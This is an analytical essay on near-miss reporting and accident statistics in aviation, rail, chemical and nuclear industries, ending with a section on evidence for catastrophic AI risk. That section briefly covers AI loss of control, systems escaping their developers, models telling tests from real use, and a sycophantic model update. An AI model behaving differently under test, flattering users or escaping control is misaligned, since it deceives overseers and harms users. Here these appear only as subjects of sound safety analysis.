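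A ratio can also mislead when it mixes different kinds of accident. If one fall in 1,000 at a refinery kills somebody, and so does one gas release in ten, then 1,000 falls and 10 releases would cause two deaths on average. Preventing 90% of the falls would cut the total number of events by 89%, but expected deaths by only 45%. This can happen even if fatal falls have exactly the same causes as harmless falls, and fatal releases the same causes as harmless releases.

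American figures in the 1980 edition fit this pattern. Over forty years the rate of injuries fell by 80%, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. An injury had therefore become about 65% more likely to result in death or permanent total disability. Electricity accounted for 13% of these outcomes but a negligible share of lesser injuries. Wright correctly objects that electricity is a type of accident, not a cause. The finding is still important for a safety manager, who would learn almost nothing about electrocution from a file of minor injuries.

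### Comparing causes

To test the hypothesis properly, researchers have to establish and compare the causes of events at different levels of severity. Wright did this for one British railway company. She collected 240 incidents, of which 17 had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused damage and 198 were near misses. She coded each for 21 possible factors, such as inattention, fatigue, poor training and faulty procedures. Only three differed significantly between the levels of severity: training, procedures, and errors from lack of knowledge. She concluded that the results gave the hypothesis "qualified support".

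The support is weaker than three out of 21 suggests. With so few serious cases, the test could easily miss a real difference. If a factor made up 5% of the causes of near misses and 10% of the causes of deaths and injuries, a direct comparison would not reach the usual threshold for significance. Wright also set a stricter threshold because she was making many comparisons, which is good practice but makes differences harder to find. When she grouped the factors into four broad categories, none differed significantly, although two would have at the usual 5% level. One of these, covering maintenance, training and communication between managers and staff, made up about 13% of the causes of deaths and injuries and 6% of the causes of near misses.

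Even that difference is hard to interpret. The company held formal inquiries into its most serious accidents, while many of the near misses came from confidential reports, each by a single member of staff. Investigators who look harder find more causes, and a driver who describes his own mistake may not know that the training was poor.

The answer also depends on how broad the categories are. Wright describes an Australian study in which four combinations of events and contributing factors covered two-thirds of work deaths across all industries. If categories are so broad that farm and factory deaths appear to share the same causes, near misses and accidents probably will too. The hypothesis is then true but of little use, because people don't need a reporting system to know that inattention is dangerous.

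*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) looked only at Dutch trains that had passed a signal at danger, and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. This suggests that near misses can help a railway prevent this type of collision, but it is not evidence about derailments.

None of these comparisons addresses Amalberti's concern about combinations. Two sets of events can contain fatigue and bad procedures in the same proportions but differ in how often those factors occur together. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020) state the hypothesis in a form closer to his concern in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*. In their version, similar networks of factors may contribute to both near misses and accidents.

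### Comparing rates

Critics of the hypothesis rely mostly on another kind of study, which tests whether places or periods with more minor events also have more deaths.

In the best-known example, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compared each major American airline's rate of non-fatal events from January 1990 to March 1996 with the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents. Airlines with more non-fatal events therefore had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger death, the opposite of what one would expect if minor events predicted deaths. Barnett had remarked in 1997, in slides for the American aviation research centre NEXTOR, that non-fatal events become a worse indicator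 as the minor ones are removed.

This result doesn't show that incidents and accidents have different causes, although Dekker and Pitzer cite it as evidence that they do. Fatal accidents were so rare that Barnett and Wang found no statistically significant difference in risk between the main carriers over the ten years to 1996. USAir's death risk was about five times that of its competitors in those years, but about a fifth of theirs in the previous decade. If the differences in mortality are mostly luck, incident counts could not have predicted them, even if incidents and accidents share causes. The correlations are also weak for so few airlines. With ten carriers, for instance, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

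The correlations may also be lower because the airlines that took most care to prevent accidents recorded more of their minor incidents. Barnett and Wang sensibly conclude that counts of non-fatal events don't help to rank airlines by safety, but that safety staff must still learn what they can from each event.

Dekker and Pitzer report a much stronger correlation, of −0.82, between the rates of incidents and deaths in Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. They take this to mean that building sites with fewer reported incidents had more deaths. But the correlation comes from a study of business cycles by Saloniemi and Oksanen, which according to Wright used figures such as unemployment, working hours and the volume of building under way. The study therefore probably compared years rather than sites.

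A slump could produce such a correlation without any change in what causes accidents. Workers who fear for their jobs may not report an injury, but deaths get reported anyway. Money can also distort the recorded severity of injuries. Unskilled workers had twice the accident risk of carpenters, yet carpenters had more accidents that led to a month or more of sick leave. Saloniemi and Oksanen suggested that carpenters could better afford to stay at home.

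Other comparisons show the opposite. In oil exploration and production, the correlation between deaths and injuries serious enough to cause lost working time was 0.66. The correlations range from strongly negative to fairly strongly positive, as one would expect if they depend on who reports and which kinds of accident each industry has.

### Texas City

In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Dekker and Pitzer list BP among the companies that had reported high levels of safety, measured by low injury and incident counts, before a disaster. Before the explosion BP had also cut several thousand American jobs and outsourced work on refining technology, and many experienced engineers had left. An injury rate would not reflect the loss of these engineers, because knowing how a refinery can explode does little to prevent common injuries such as falls on the stairs.

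Chemical companies distinguish between personal safety, which covers falls, cuts and strained backs, and process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances under control. Wright reviews evidence suggesting that the two are largely unrelated. A 1993 study of chemical plants found little or no correlation between injuries that led to lost working time and leaks of hazardous material. The safety researcher Andrew Hale found that almost all such injuries at one Dutch chemical plant happened during activities like walking around the site, away from the chemical process.

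Dekker and Pitzer think that counting minor events can cause harm, as well as fail to reveal the danger of a major accident. When the counts approach zero, managers come to believe that risk is under control and stop looking for it. Staff spend their time investigating trivial events because the company assumes that everything is preventable. Paperwork can also crowd out judgment about what is dangerous. In 2008, two years before the Macondo blowout, BP warned that it had "too many risk processes" to manage effectively.

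Texas City refutes the idea that few injuries mean a safe refinery, but it doesn't show that a low injury rate makes a disaster more likely. Dekker and Pitzer's other examples have the same limit, because a list of disasters leaves out firms with equally good safety figures and no disaster. Their examples include a fertiliser company in Texas where 15 people died in 2013 and a railway whose derailed wagons killed 47 in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic.

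The case is also an argument against relying on counts of minor injuries such as sprained ankles. A refinery could give those much less attention and still collect reports of leaks, overfilled vessels or ignored alarms, which concern the same process that can explode.

### When near misses are representative

Based on results like these, Hale proposes a separate triangle for each type of event, containing only minor events that could have become serious. The triangle for train collisions would include a near miss between two trains but not a twisted ankle on the platform.

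Sorting by type is not enough if some near misses of the same type are much more dangerous than others. Suppose, for simplicity, that each event involves one factor, that factor i appears in fᵢ events a year, and that a fraction cᵢ of those events end in an accident. When accidents are rare, the factor's share of near misses is about fᵢ/Σf, but its share of accidents is fᵢcᵢ/Σfc. The two shares are equal for every factor only if c is the same for all factors.

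Suppose that vehicles stray onto the runway at the foggy airport 90 times in clear weather and 10 times in fog, and that the chance of a collision is one in 100,000 for each clear-weather incident and one in 1,000 for each incident in fog. Fog then accounts for 10% of the incidents but about 92% of the expected collisions. An analyst who counted reports would put most of the effort into clear days, but would concentrate on fog after weighting each report by its chance of becoming a collision, as nuclear regulators do with precursors.

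A study of blood transfusion supports this kind of selection. Kaplan, Battles and Mercer (1998) compared the causes of near misses and actual events in 371 reports. Near misses that could have killed or seriously harmed a patient did not differ significantly in their causes from events that did. Where there was no potential for harm, the causes of near misses and actual events differed. The study used very broad categories and an unusually strict threshold for counting a difference, so it may have missed some differences.

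It is difficult to judge how serious an incident could have been. When British railway staff rated their own confidential reports, they judged a third of the incidents to be potentially fatal. Wright suspects that some people exaggerated to be taken seriously and that others imagined every possible failure happening at once. A rating scale for the system's administrators was also unreliable.

The reports must also be a representative sample of the incidents that occur. Schildmeijer, Unbeck and colleagues (2013), in *Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work*, searched the records of 350 admissions to a Swedish orthopaedic department and found 118 incidents that had reached a patient without causing harm. Five reporting systems together had recorded 16 such incidents, ten of which were also among the 118. Reports can miss most incidents and still be representative. Drug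 errors made up 56% of the incidents in both groups, although 16 reports are too few to rule out other differences.

Even a representative sample of near misses is incomplete, because in each one a defence or luck prevented an accident. Reports of stray vehicles can show why drivers enter the runway, but they include no case in which the pilot failed to see the vehicle in time.

Analysts can therefore study near misses in place of accidents when both are the same type of event, when they can judge how close each near miss came to being an accident, and when staff report the dangerous ones at least as readily as the rest. None of these studies followed one industry as its accidents became rarer, so Amalberti's claim that reports become less representative as safety improves remains untested. There is good reason to expect this of raw report counts, however, because engineers build the strongest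 defences against the hazards they see most often. In a very safe system, the most common reports may well concern the events least likely to kill anyone.

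## Did safety stop improving, and were the warnings already on file?

Amalberti's argument implies two things that people can check against history. If the familiar safety tools no longer work in an ultra-safe industry, its accident rate should stop falling. If the remaining accidents come from combinations of harmless-looking conditions, investigators should find little in the files that anyone could have acted on beforehand.

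### The plateau in airline safety

Hart based his description of a plateau on Boeing's figures up to 2002, and he listed health care, chemical manufacturing, nuclear power and several other industries where safety had also levelled off. If Dekker's limit of 10⁻⁷ per operation holds, such a plateau would be permanent.

In 2024, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra published a longer series in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* They calculated the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will be killed in an accident or a deliberate attack. MIT News' *Study* gives their worldwide figures.

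| Period | One passenger death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings |

A passenger's risk has halved about once a decade, even between 1988–1997 and 1998–2007, a period that overlaps with Hart's plateau. Both findings can be right, because Hart counted fatal accidents and Barnett and Reig Torra measured the risk to a passenger. If crashes remain as frequent but kill half as many people on board, the passenger's risk halves and the fatal accident rate stays the same. The largest improvement in the table came in the decade after 1998–2007, when the risk fell by almost two-thirds.

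The fatal accident rate has also fallen more recently. Willie Walsh, head of the airline trade association IATA, put it at one per 3.5 million flights for 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million for 2021–2025, according to Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*. That is a fall of about 38%.

A single year's figures are weak evidence of a trend. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal. The overall rate was 1.32 per million flights, which was better than in 2024 but slightly worse than the five-year average. The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, counted four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten in 2024 (*Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*), so the two bodies evidently count different sets of events. The fall from ten to four could be chance, because 14 accidents would split at least that unevenly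 between two years about 18% of the time if the true rate had not changed. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 over the same two years, but 260 of the 387 came from one Air India crash, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

### Has aviation passed the supposed limit?

Whether air travel is safer than Dekker's limit of 10⁻⁷ depends on the unit. One death in 13.7 million boardings is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, below the limit, but one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, still above it.

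The countries with the best records provide a better test. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups, and in the two safer groups the risk from 2018 to 2022 was about one death per 80 million boardings. Those two groups had 153 passenger deaths in seven accidents, which implies about 12 billion boardings. Assuming an average of 100 passengers per flight, that is about 120 million flights and a fatal accident rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. A true rate of 10⁻⁷ would produce an average of twelve fatal accidents over that many flights, and seven or fewer about 9% of the time.

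This is moderate evidence that the leading countries have passed 10⁻⁷ per flight. The death figures are less robust than the accident figures, because a single crash in China in 2022 accounted for 123 of the 153 passenger deaths. A lower limit may still exist, but anyone who proposes one now has to explain why it would be lower than the earlier figure.

Continued improvement does not show that incident reporting caused it. Barnett suggests a combination of causes, including collision-avoidance equipment, extensive training and the work of the FAA and the NTSB, but his paper focuses on results rather than explanations. Pooling of safety data did expand, as Hart wanted. According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the main American programme for sharing airline reports and flight data grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024. But airlines also bought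 newer aircraft in those years, and a single worldwide trend cannot separate the effect of newer aircraft from that of data sharing.

The death risk also roughly halved in the third group of countries, where it was still 36.5 times as high as in the safest group. If pooled reports were the main cause of the improvement, progress should have been fastest in the countries whose airlines share the most. The finding weakens the case for reporting only a little, because airlines everywhere fly aircraft that manufacturers have improved after reports from other countries.

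Amalberti could accept that safety kept improving. He advises mature industries to invest in new technology, so he would expect better equipment to save lives even if further reports added nothing. The accident figures are evidence against a fixed limit on safety and against the idea that aviation had run out of ways to improve, but they can't show how much each additional report contributes.

### The collision at Washington

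On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died.

The jet was landing on runway 33, which controllers used for about 7% of arrivals when traffic was landing towards the north. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a ceiling of 200 feet. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at that height over the bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach, and that the gap would be smaller farther out over the water. Many Army pilots believed the ceiling kept them clear of landing aircraft.

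Several other things went wrong that night. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. Radio interference blocked parts of his messages to the helicopter, including an instruction to pass behind the jet. The helicopter crew, flying with night-vision goggles, said they could see the jet but were probably looking at the wrong lights. Their altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low, although they were within permitted tolerances.

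This is close to the kind of accident that Amalberti describes, but the files held plenty of warnings.

| Record | What it held | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks, October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 close approaches between airliners and helicopters | Nobody routinely added them up |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 about close calls with helicopters, among 16,116 linked to the airport | Committees reviewed reports but identified no raised risk |
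| Automated alerts based on radar, June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 | Reviewers classed none as a near collision |
| Tracks on the relevant stretch of Route 4, January 2024 to January 2025 | 260 of 523 flights broke the ceiling at least once | The FAA had not used them for this purpose |
| Army near-miss reports, October 2019 to February 2025 | 24, none of them near the airport | None to use |

The figure of 15,214 comes from radar data, according to the final report. The NTSB's chair had said in March 2025 that the data came from a voluntary reporting system, FlightGlobal reported, which makes it sound as if pilots had filed thousands of warnings. The figure includes every case in which the two aircraft were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically, or 1.6% of 944,179 airline operations. In many of these cases, the pilots may have been watching each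 other and following the local rules.

By a narrower count, the aircraft came within 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other on 210 occasions, about 65 a year. Airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year about close calls with helicopters. The two sets may not overlap much, but the comparison suggests that people reported a fair share of the worst encounters. Price (2026) told the Board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the reports described the same problems investigators found after the crash, including poor communication and helicopters flying too high.

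Some controllers at the airport had also recognized the danger. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 away from the river, over a motorway to the east. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. In 2022 the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the collision later happened. The FAA refused because its charting rules reserved the word "hotspot" for dangers on the ground.

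The reviewers of the automated alerts mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, but a helicopter could pass very close to an airliner without breaking one. The FAA also could not show that anyone had done the required annual reviews of the route.

There were also gaps in data collection. The helicopter pilots' brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision, and the Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters for safety. Below 900 feet, airliners' collision-avoidance equipment gives no instructions to climb or descend, because they would be too disruptive so close to the ground. PSA required its pilots to report those instructions but not milder warnings, so a close call low over the river could easily go unreported. About half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record the milder warnings in a form that their airlines' monitoring programmes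 could use.

These gaps explain why the Army and PSA did not recognise the danger, but they do not excuse the FAA, which had access to most of the records. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the FAA's failures to review available data and to act on recommendations, along with its placement of the route so close to the runway approach.

### Would the danger have stood out?

All this looks more alarming in hindsight than it would have beforehand. None of the 15,214 approaches ended in a collision. Airliners near the airport received 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. The airport ranked 114th of 257, so an analyst working down the list would have examined 113 others first.

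But the ranking was a poor measure of this danger, because the equipment gives no such instructions at the height where the two aircraft collided. An airport with many conflicts just above the river could therefore look safer than average.

The controllers' shortlist was much better because it named only three places. If controllers at each of the 257 airports had nominated three places, and an analyst had spent two weeks on each place, checking all 771 would have taken about 34 years of one analyst's working time, or one year for a team of 34. The FAA could have afforded that, even if almost every place turned out to be harmless. Moving routes would have cost more, but only a few places would have needed it.

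The long record without a collision should not have reassured anyone either. The FAA first published the helicopter chart in 1986, so by January 2025 the route had gone almost 39 years without a collision. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a collision risk as high as about 8% a year. The FAA could have decided that a 75-foot gap was too small without predicting this accident.

### The two 737 MAX crashes

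Reports of close calls in Washington went back years. Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed within two years of the model entering service, so airlines had far less time to report problems.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manuals. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

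The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the evening before, with the same faulty sensor. That crew switched off the motors that move the tail and landed safely in Jakarta. They described wrong instrument readings in the technical log, but not the continuous stall warning or how they had regained control. Indonesia's investigators listed this omission among the crash's contributing factors. A full report might have kept the aircraft on the ground, but the airline would have had only a few hours to read it and act.

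Other evidence was in Boeing's development records. The 2020 final report of the US House transport committee describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in error, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that airline pilots would react within about four seconds. No airline could have reported this hazard before the aircraft entered service, and few pilots would have known what to call it afterwards.

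The second crash is harder to excuse because the FAA knew about the danger. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a correction, the software could cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. The FAA had already sent pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, accepting the risk for what it expected to be a short time.

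The House committee was searching with hindsight. It gathered about 600,000 pages of records, and a search that large would turn up some worrying messages in almost any aircraft programme. Sensors of this kind had also failed on earlier airliners without causing a crash, but on the MAX the same fault could move the tail, so those years of experience no longer applied. After the first crash, however, the FAA had the wreck, the mechanism and a forecast, so it did not have to pick out a weak signal among thousands.

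### Rust at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977, found a cavity about the size of an American football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and its boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water. The NRC's precursor programme later scored the event at 6 × 10⁻³, six times its threshold for a "significant" precursor.

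The plant's staff had seen signs of the leak for years. In 2000 they filed a record of rust-coloured deposits on the lid in the plant's reporting system. Rust also clogged an air monitor's filters so quickly that workers had to change them every day or two. Engineers blamed leaking joints above the lid, a familiar and much less dangerous source of boric acid.

Their explanation was plausible. Boric acid deposits were common at reactors of this type, and several other plants had cracked nozzles, but none had lost nearly as much steel. An inspector who treated every white deposit as an emergency would have been wrong nearly every time. But they should have given more weight to the red colour, because boric acid is white and the red had to be rust from steel corroding somewhere.

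Reporting also helped prevent an accident. In early 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks around its nozzles. The NRC alerted the owners of similar reactors and asked those at highest risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner asked for a delay, and the NRC agreed to wait until February 2002, although its staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down. The inspection led to the discovery of the cavity, so the warning from Oconee arrived in time, unlike the one from Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident.

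### Blayais and Fukushima

On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dyke around the Blayais nuclear plant in south-west France. The flood spread through underground rooms and disabled safety pumps at two reactors, but the fuel was unharmed. Before the storm, the operator had concluded that the dyke should be higher but had postponed the work. Afterwards it raised the dyke and reviewed flood protection at its other plants.

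Any owner of a coastal reactor could have learned from Blayais that one flood can disable safeguards that engineers had treated as independent. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where most of the reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. The water flooded emergency generators and electrical panels, and three reactors melted down.

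No incident report from Fukushima could have described such a wave, because none had ever hit the plant. The warning came from earthquake research. In 2002 a Japanese government panel estimated a 20% chance that a large tsunami-generating earthquake would occur somewhere along the offshore trench within 30 years. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, used the panel's work to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers doubted the assumptions and asked a professional society to study the question further. TEPCO gave its regulator the figure four days before the tsunami.

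TEPCO's managers could fairly say that the forecast covered a long coast and that the chance for any one stretch was lower. Most plants that prepared for such a wave would have waited decades without seeing one. But the operator of Tokai No. 2, further down the same coast, had responded to a new local estimate by raising the wall around its seawater pumps. The work was unfinished when the tsunami arrived, but the plant kept two of its three emergency generators and shut down safely.

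### More reports or better use of old ones

The warnings in these cases failed at different points.

| Case | Missing or outside what people reported | Held but not examined | Examined and discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2025 | Army pilots' close calls; many low-altitude warnings | Radar tracks; breaches of the ceiling | Controllers' proposals; automated alerts |
| First 737 MAX crash | Key details of the previous flight | None known | The simulator session |
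| Second 737 MAX crash | None known | None known | The FAA's forecast |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | The cavity itself, hidden under deposits | None known | Red deposits; clogged filters |
| Fukushima, 2011 | A wave larger than any the plant had met | None known | The 2008 calculation |

There was some warning in every one of these cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people remember these cases partly for their ignored warnings, and an inquiry with legal powers will nearly always find some warning. Quevedo (2013) says in *Ultimate Indicator* that analysts often recognise precursors only when they investigate an accident, and that the usual way of rating hazards one at a time can make each seem unimportant, even when their interaction would be deadly. A fair test would compare a random sample of accidents with an equally large sample of similar warnings that led to nothing, but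 nobody seems to have done this for an ultra-safe industry.

Still, the Washington case counts against Amalberti's worry about combinations. Nobody would have predicted the full combination, but controllers had recognised that the route under the approach path was dangerous in itself, and moving it would have prevented the combination.

His conclusion about further reports is better supported. One more airline pilot's report about a helicopter would have been roughly the nineteenth that year, and because the FAA had not acted on the others, it would have added almost nothing. It would have been much more useful to an agency prepared to move the route. At Davis-Besse and TEPCO, too, the people in charge already had a reason to act.

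Even a few reports could have been valuable to the Army, which had none from the area, and so could the details missing from the Lion Air log. Collecting more information therefore makes sense where a whole group of people files nothing or where the rules exclude the most dangerous moments. Elsewhere, the money would do more good if spent on analysis and changes.

Several of the NTSB's recommendations after the collision follow this approach. The Board wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly tell operators when their aircraft are involved in one. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its flights had been setting off airliners' alarms. The Board also wants the Army to monitor its helicopters' flight data and find out why its pilots don't report.

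The controllers who wanted to move Route 4 had already told their managers, so better sharing would not have been enough. The NTSB could find no record of their requests or of any reply. If the FAA had been required to answer them in writing, someone would have had to justify a gap of 75 feet.

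## The view that catastrophic AI risk lacks usable incident data from the start

The FAA had decades of flights to learn from before the Washington collision. Nobody has such a record for the worst accident people fear from artificial intelligence, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call "loss of control" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In such an accident, one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

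On this view, catastrophic AI risk has had few usable incidents from the start, because the hazard is new or because its first occurrence may be catastrophic. Nobody has shown that AI is safe, although it looks even safer than the airlines by a simple count of catastrophes, since it has never caused one. The shortage of accidents is all that AI is known to have in common with an ultra-safe system.

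### Why the accident file is empty

A low accident count can have very different explanations.

| Why there are few accidents | Example | What more years of operation would bring |
|---|---|---|
| People have made the system safe | Airlines, after decades of crashes and repairs | An occasional accident that investigators can study |
| The hazard is new | The Boeing 737 MAX before October 2018 | Accidents, if the system is dangerous |
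| The first occurrence may be irrecoverable | An AI system that permanently takes control from people | No accident, or one that comes too late to learn from |

Amalberti's argument that incident reporting has little to offer when accidents are rare applies only to systems like aviation, which people made safe after decades of accidents they could learn from. AI developers have no past catastrophes to learn from, so the first informative report about how one might happen could be very valuable.

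A new system's safety record can be misleading. The 737 MAX had no fatal accidents before the Lion Air crash, although every aircraft already carried the dangerous software.

AI's accident record may be even less informative. Bengio and colleagues say that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, though they cover only evidence published before December 2025, which excludes the incidents of 2026. If they were right, the absence of such accidents reflected the systems' weakness and was not evidence that anyone had them under control.

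They call the evidence on AI risks "uneven". It is robust for existing harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For risks from future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory, and there is still "insufficient evidence to reliably determine" whether today's behaviour would develop into loss of control. Developers also cannot give the numerical assurance that mature safety-critical industries often require. Most of their published safety frameworks do not set a numerical limit on risk, so there is no equivalent of aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour to test against.

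Part of the shortage exists simply because organisations do not collect the data. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Developers and regulators could introduce such monitoring before a catastrophe occurs.

### When the first failure may be the last

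Several authors argue that trial and error cannot make advanced AI safe. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) contrast the problem with computer security, where defenders try to reduce the number of successful attacks because organisations usually survive them. They write that a single failure of an AI system far more capable than people may cause "a catastrophic event without a chance for recovery", so the aim has to be zero failures, which they consider unachievable. They also collected a list of AI failures in general, which they expected to become more frequent and more serious.

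If an accident can happen only once, a low rate is not enough. Airlines still have several fatal accidents a year for investigators to study. For an irrecoverable accident, the important figure is the chance that it ever happens. Suppose developers plan N more runs of an AI system and want that chance to be below 1%. The rate per run must then be below 0.01/N. By the rule of three, supporting such a rate takes

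3 ÷ (0.01/N) = 300N

clean runs. The developers would need 300 times as many accident-free runs behind them as they have planned, which is out of reach for a product whose use is growing.

Machine learning theorists have met the same difficulty. An algorithm that learns by trial and error makes most of its mistakes early and recovers the losses later. If it makes 100 mistakes in a million steps and loses one point for each, its average loss is only 0.0001 points per step. But if one mistake ends the run, the algorithm cannot recover. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore concludes that such algorithms "only work when catastrophe is assumed to be impossible". *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds that nearly all of learning theory assumes that every error is recoverable, whereas a self-driving car cannot make up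 for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. Both papers propose that the machine should ask a human supervisor for help.

These results concern a single machine that learns from its own mistakes. A crash may destroy one car, but its manufacturer can study the wreck and correct all the others. The results apply to safety researchers only if the failure also prevents them from trying again.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three claims about a failure that people often conflate: that people must avoid it the first time, that they could not learn from it afterwards, and that they cannot learn enough beforehand from similar cases with lower stakes. The first two are true of drinking from a new bottle of water that might contain poison, but nobody worries because there is good reason to think the water is safe. Carlsmith thinks the third is at the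 core of the worry about AI. Engineers got the moon landing right at the first attempt because they had worked in settings similar enough to give them confidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for some two decades, accepted in 2022 that "we can gather all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems". In the discussion under his 2026 post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, one commenter suggests that researchers may learn some things but still not enough. Another quotes Paul Christiano, who expects experiments and trial and error to teach researchers a lot. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones, and nobody has measured that.

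Whether the first failure is irrecoverable also depends partly on what people do. Carlsmith wants to ensure that no single AI system could ever defeat everyone else. In such a world, one agent might escape from its developer six months before another, which would give people time to contain the first. Each contained escape would be an incident to learn from. He is less hopeful about preventing many AI systems from acting together, because people may need some of those systems to restrain the others.

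*AI Safety* (2024) makes a more pessimistic argument. If a failure is certain, and will be worse the more powerful the system has become, then a safety measure that only postpones it does harm, like a rope that helps a climber reach a height from which a fall is fatal. The argument fails if the measure also makes the failure less likely. Even so, preventing every small failure does deprive people of failures they could have survived and studied.

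### A million clean runs of the old model

Even where failures are survivable, experience may not accumulate, because developers replace their models within months. If an AI agent completes a million tasks without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its catastrophe rate is at most about 3 in a million. But that bound may not apply to the developer's next model.

The old record is stronger evidence about the new model when the two are more similar. A simple way to express this is to count only a share w of the old runs, which makes the bound for the new model 3/(w × 1,000,000).

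| Share of the old evidence carried over | Old runs that count | Upper bound on the new model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |
| 50% | 500,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10% | 100,000 | 30 in a million |
| 1% | 10,000 | 300 in a million |
| 0% | 0 | none |

Replacing models repeatedly limits what even a perfect record can show. If every model completes a million clean runs and half of the accumulated evidence carries over at each replacement, the total is 1,000,000 + 500,000 + 250,000 and so on, which never exceeds two million. The upper bound on the failure rate then never falls below 1.5 in a million, however long the record lasts. If a share w carries over, the limit is 1,000,000/(1 − w) runs. Supporting a rate of one in a million takes three million runs, so more than two-thirds of the evidence must carry over each time. For a rate of 10⁻⁷, the required share is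 about 97%.

Counting a fixed share may still be too generous. Suppose an observer who began in ignorance is now 95% sure that the old model's rate is below 3 in a million. The observer thinks there is a 90% chance that the new model is at least as safe, and otherwise knows nothing about it. The observer can then be only about 86% sure that the new model's rate is below 3 in a million. Another hundred million clean runs of the old model would bring that figure close to 90%, but no number of runs would raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about whether the old model is relevant to the new one.

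There are good reasons for such doubt. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, might have combined to cause the problem. Even the instructions that developers put before every conversation can affect a model's behavior. In May 2025, after someone altered these instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok, it began to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a clean test record may not show how even the same model will behave outside the test.

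Analysts' categories can also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a scheme for sorting AI incidents by technical method, if written before the transformer (the design behind most of today's leading models), would now put most incidents under "other". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to publish an update between their yearly reports because the field was moving too quickly.

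An optimist could answer that AI developers can replace the lost evidence very quickly. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them made only one request a week, the systems would receive a million requests about every 14 minutes.

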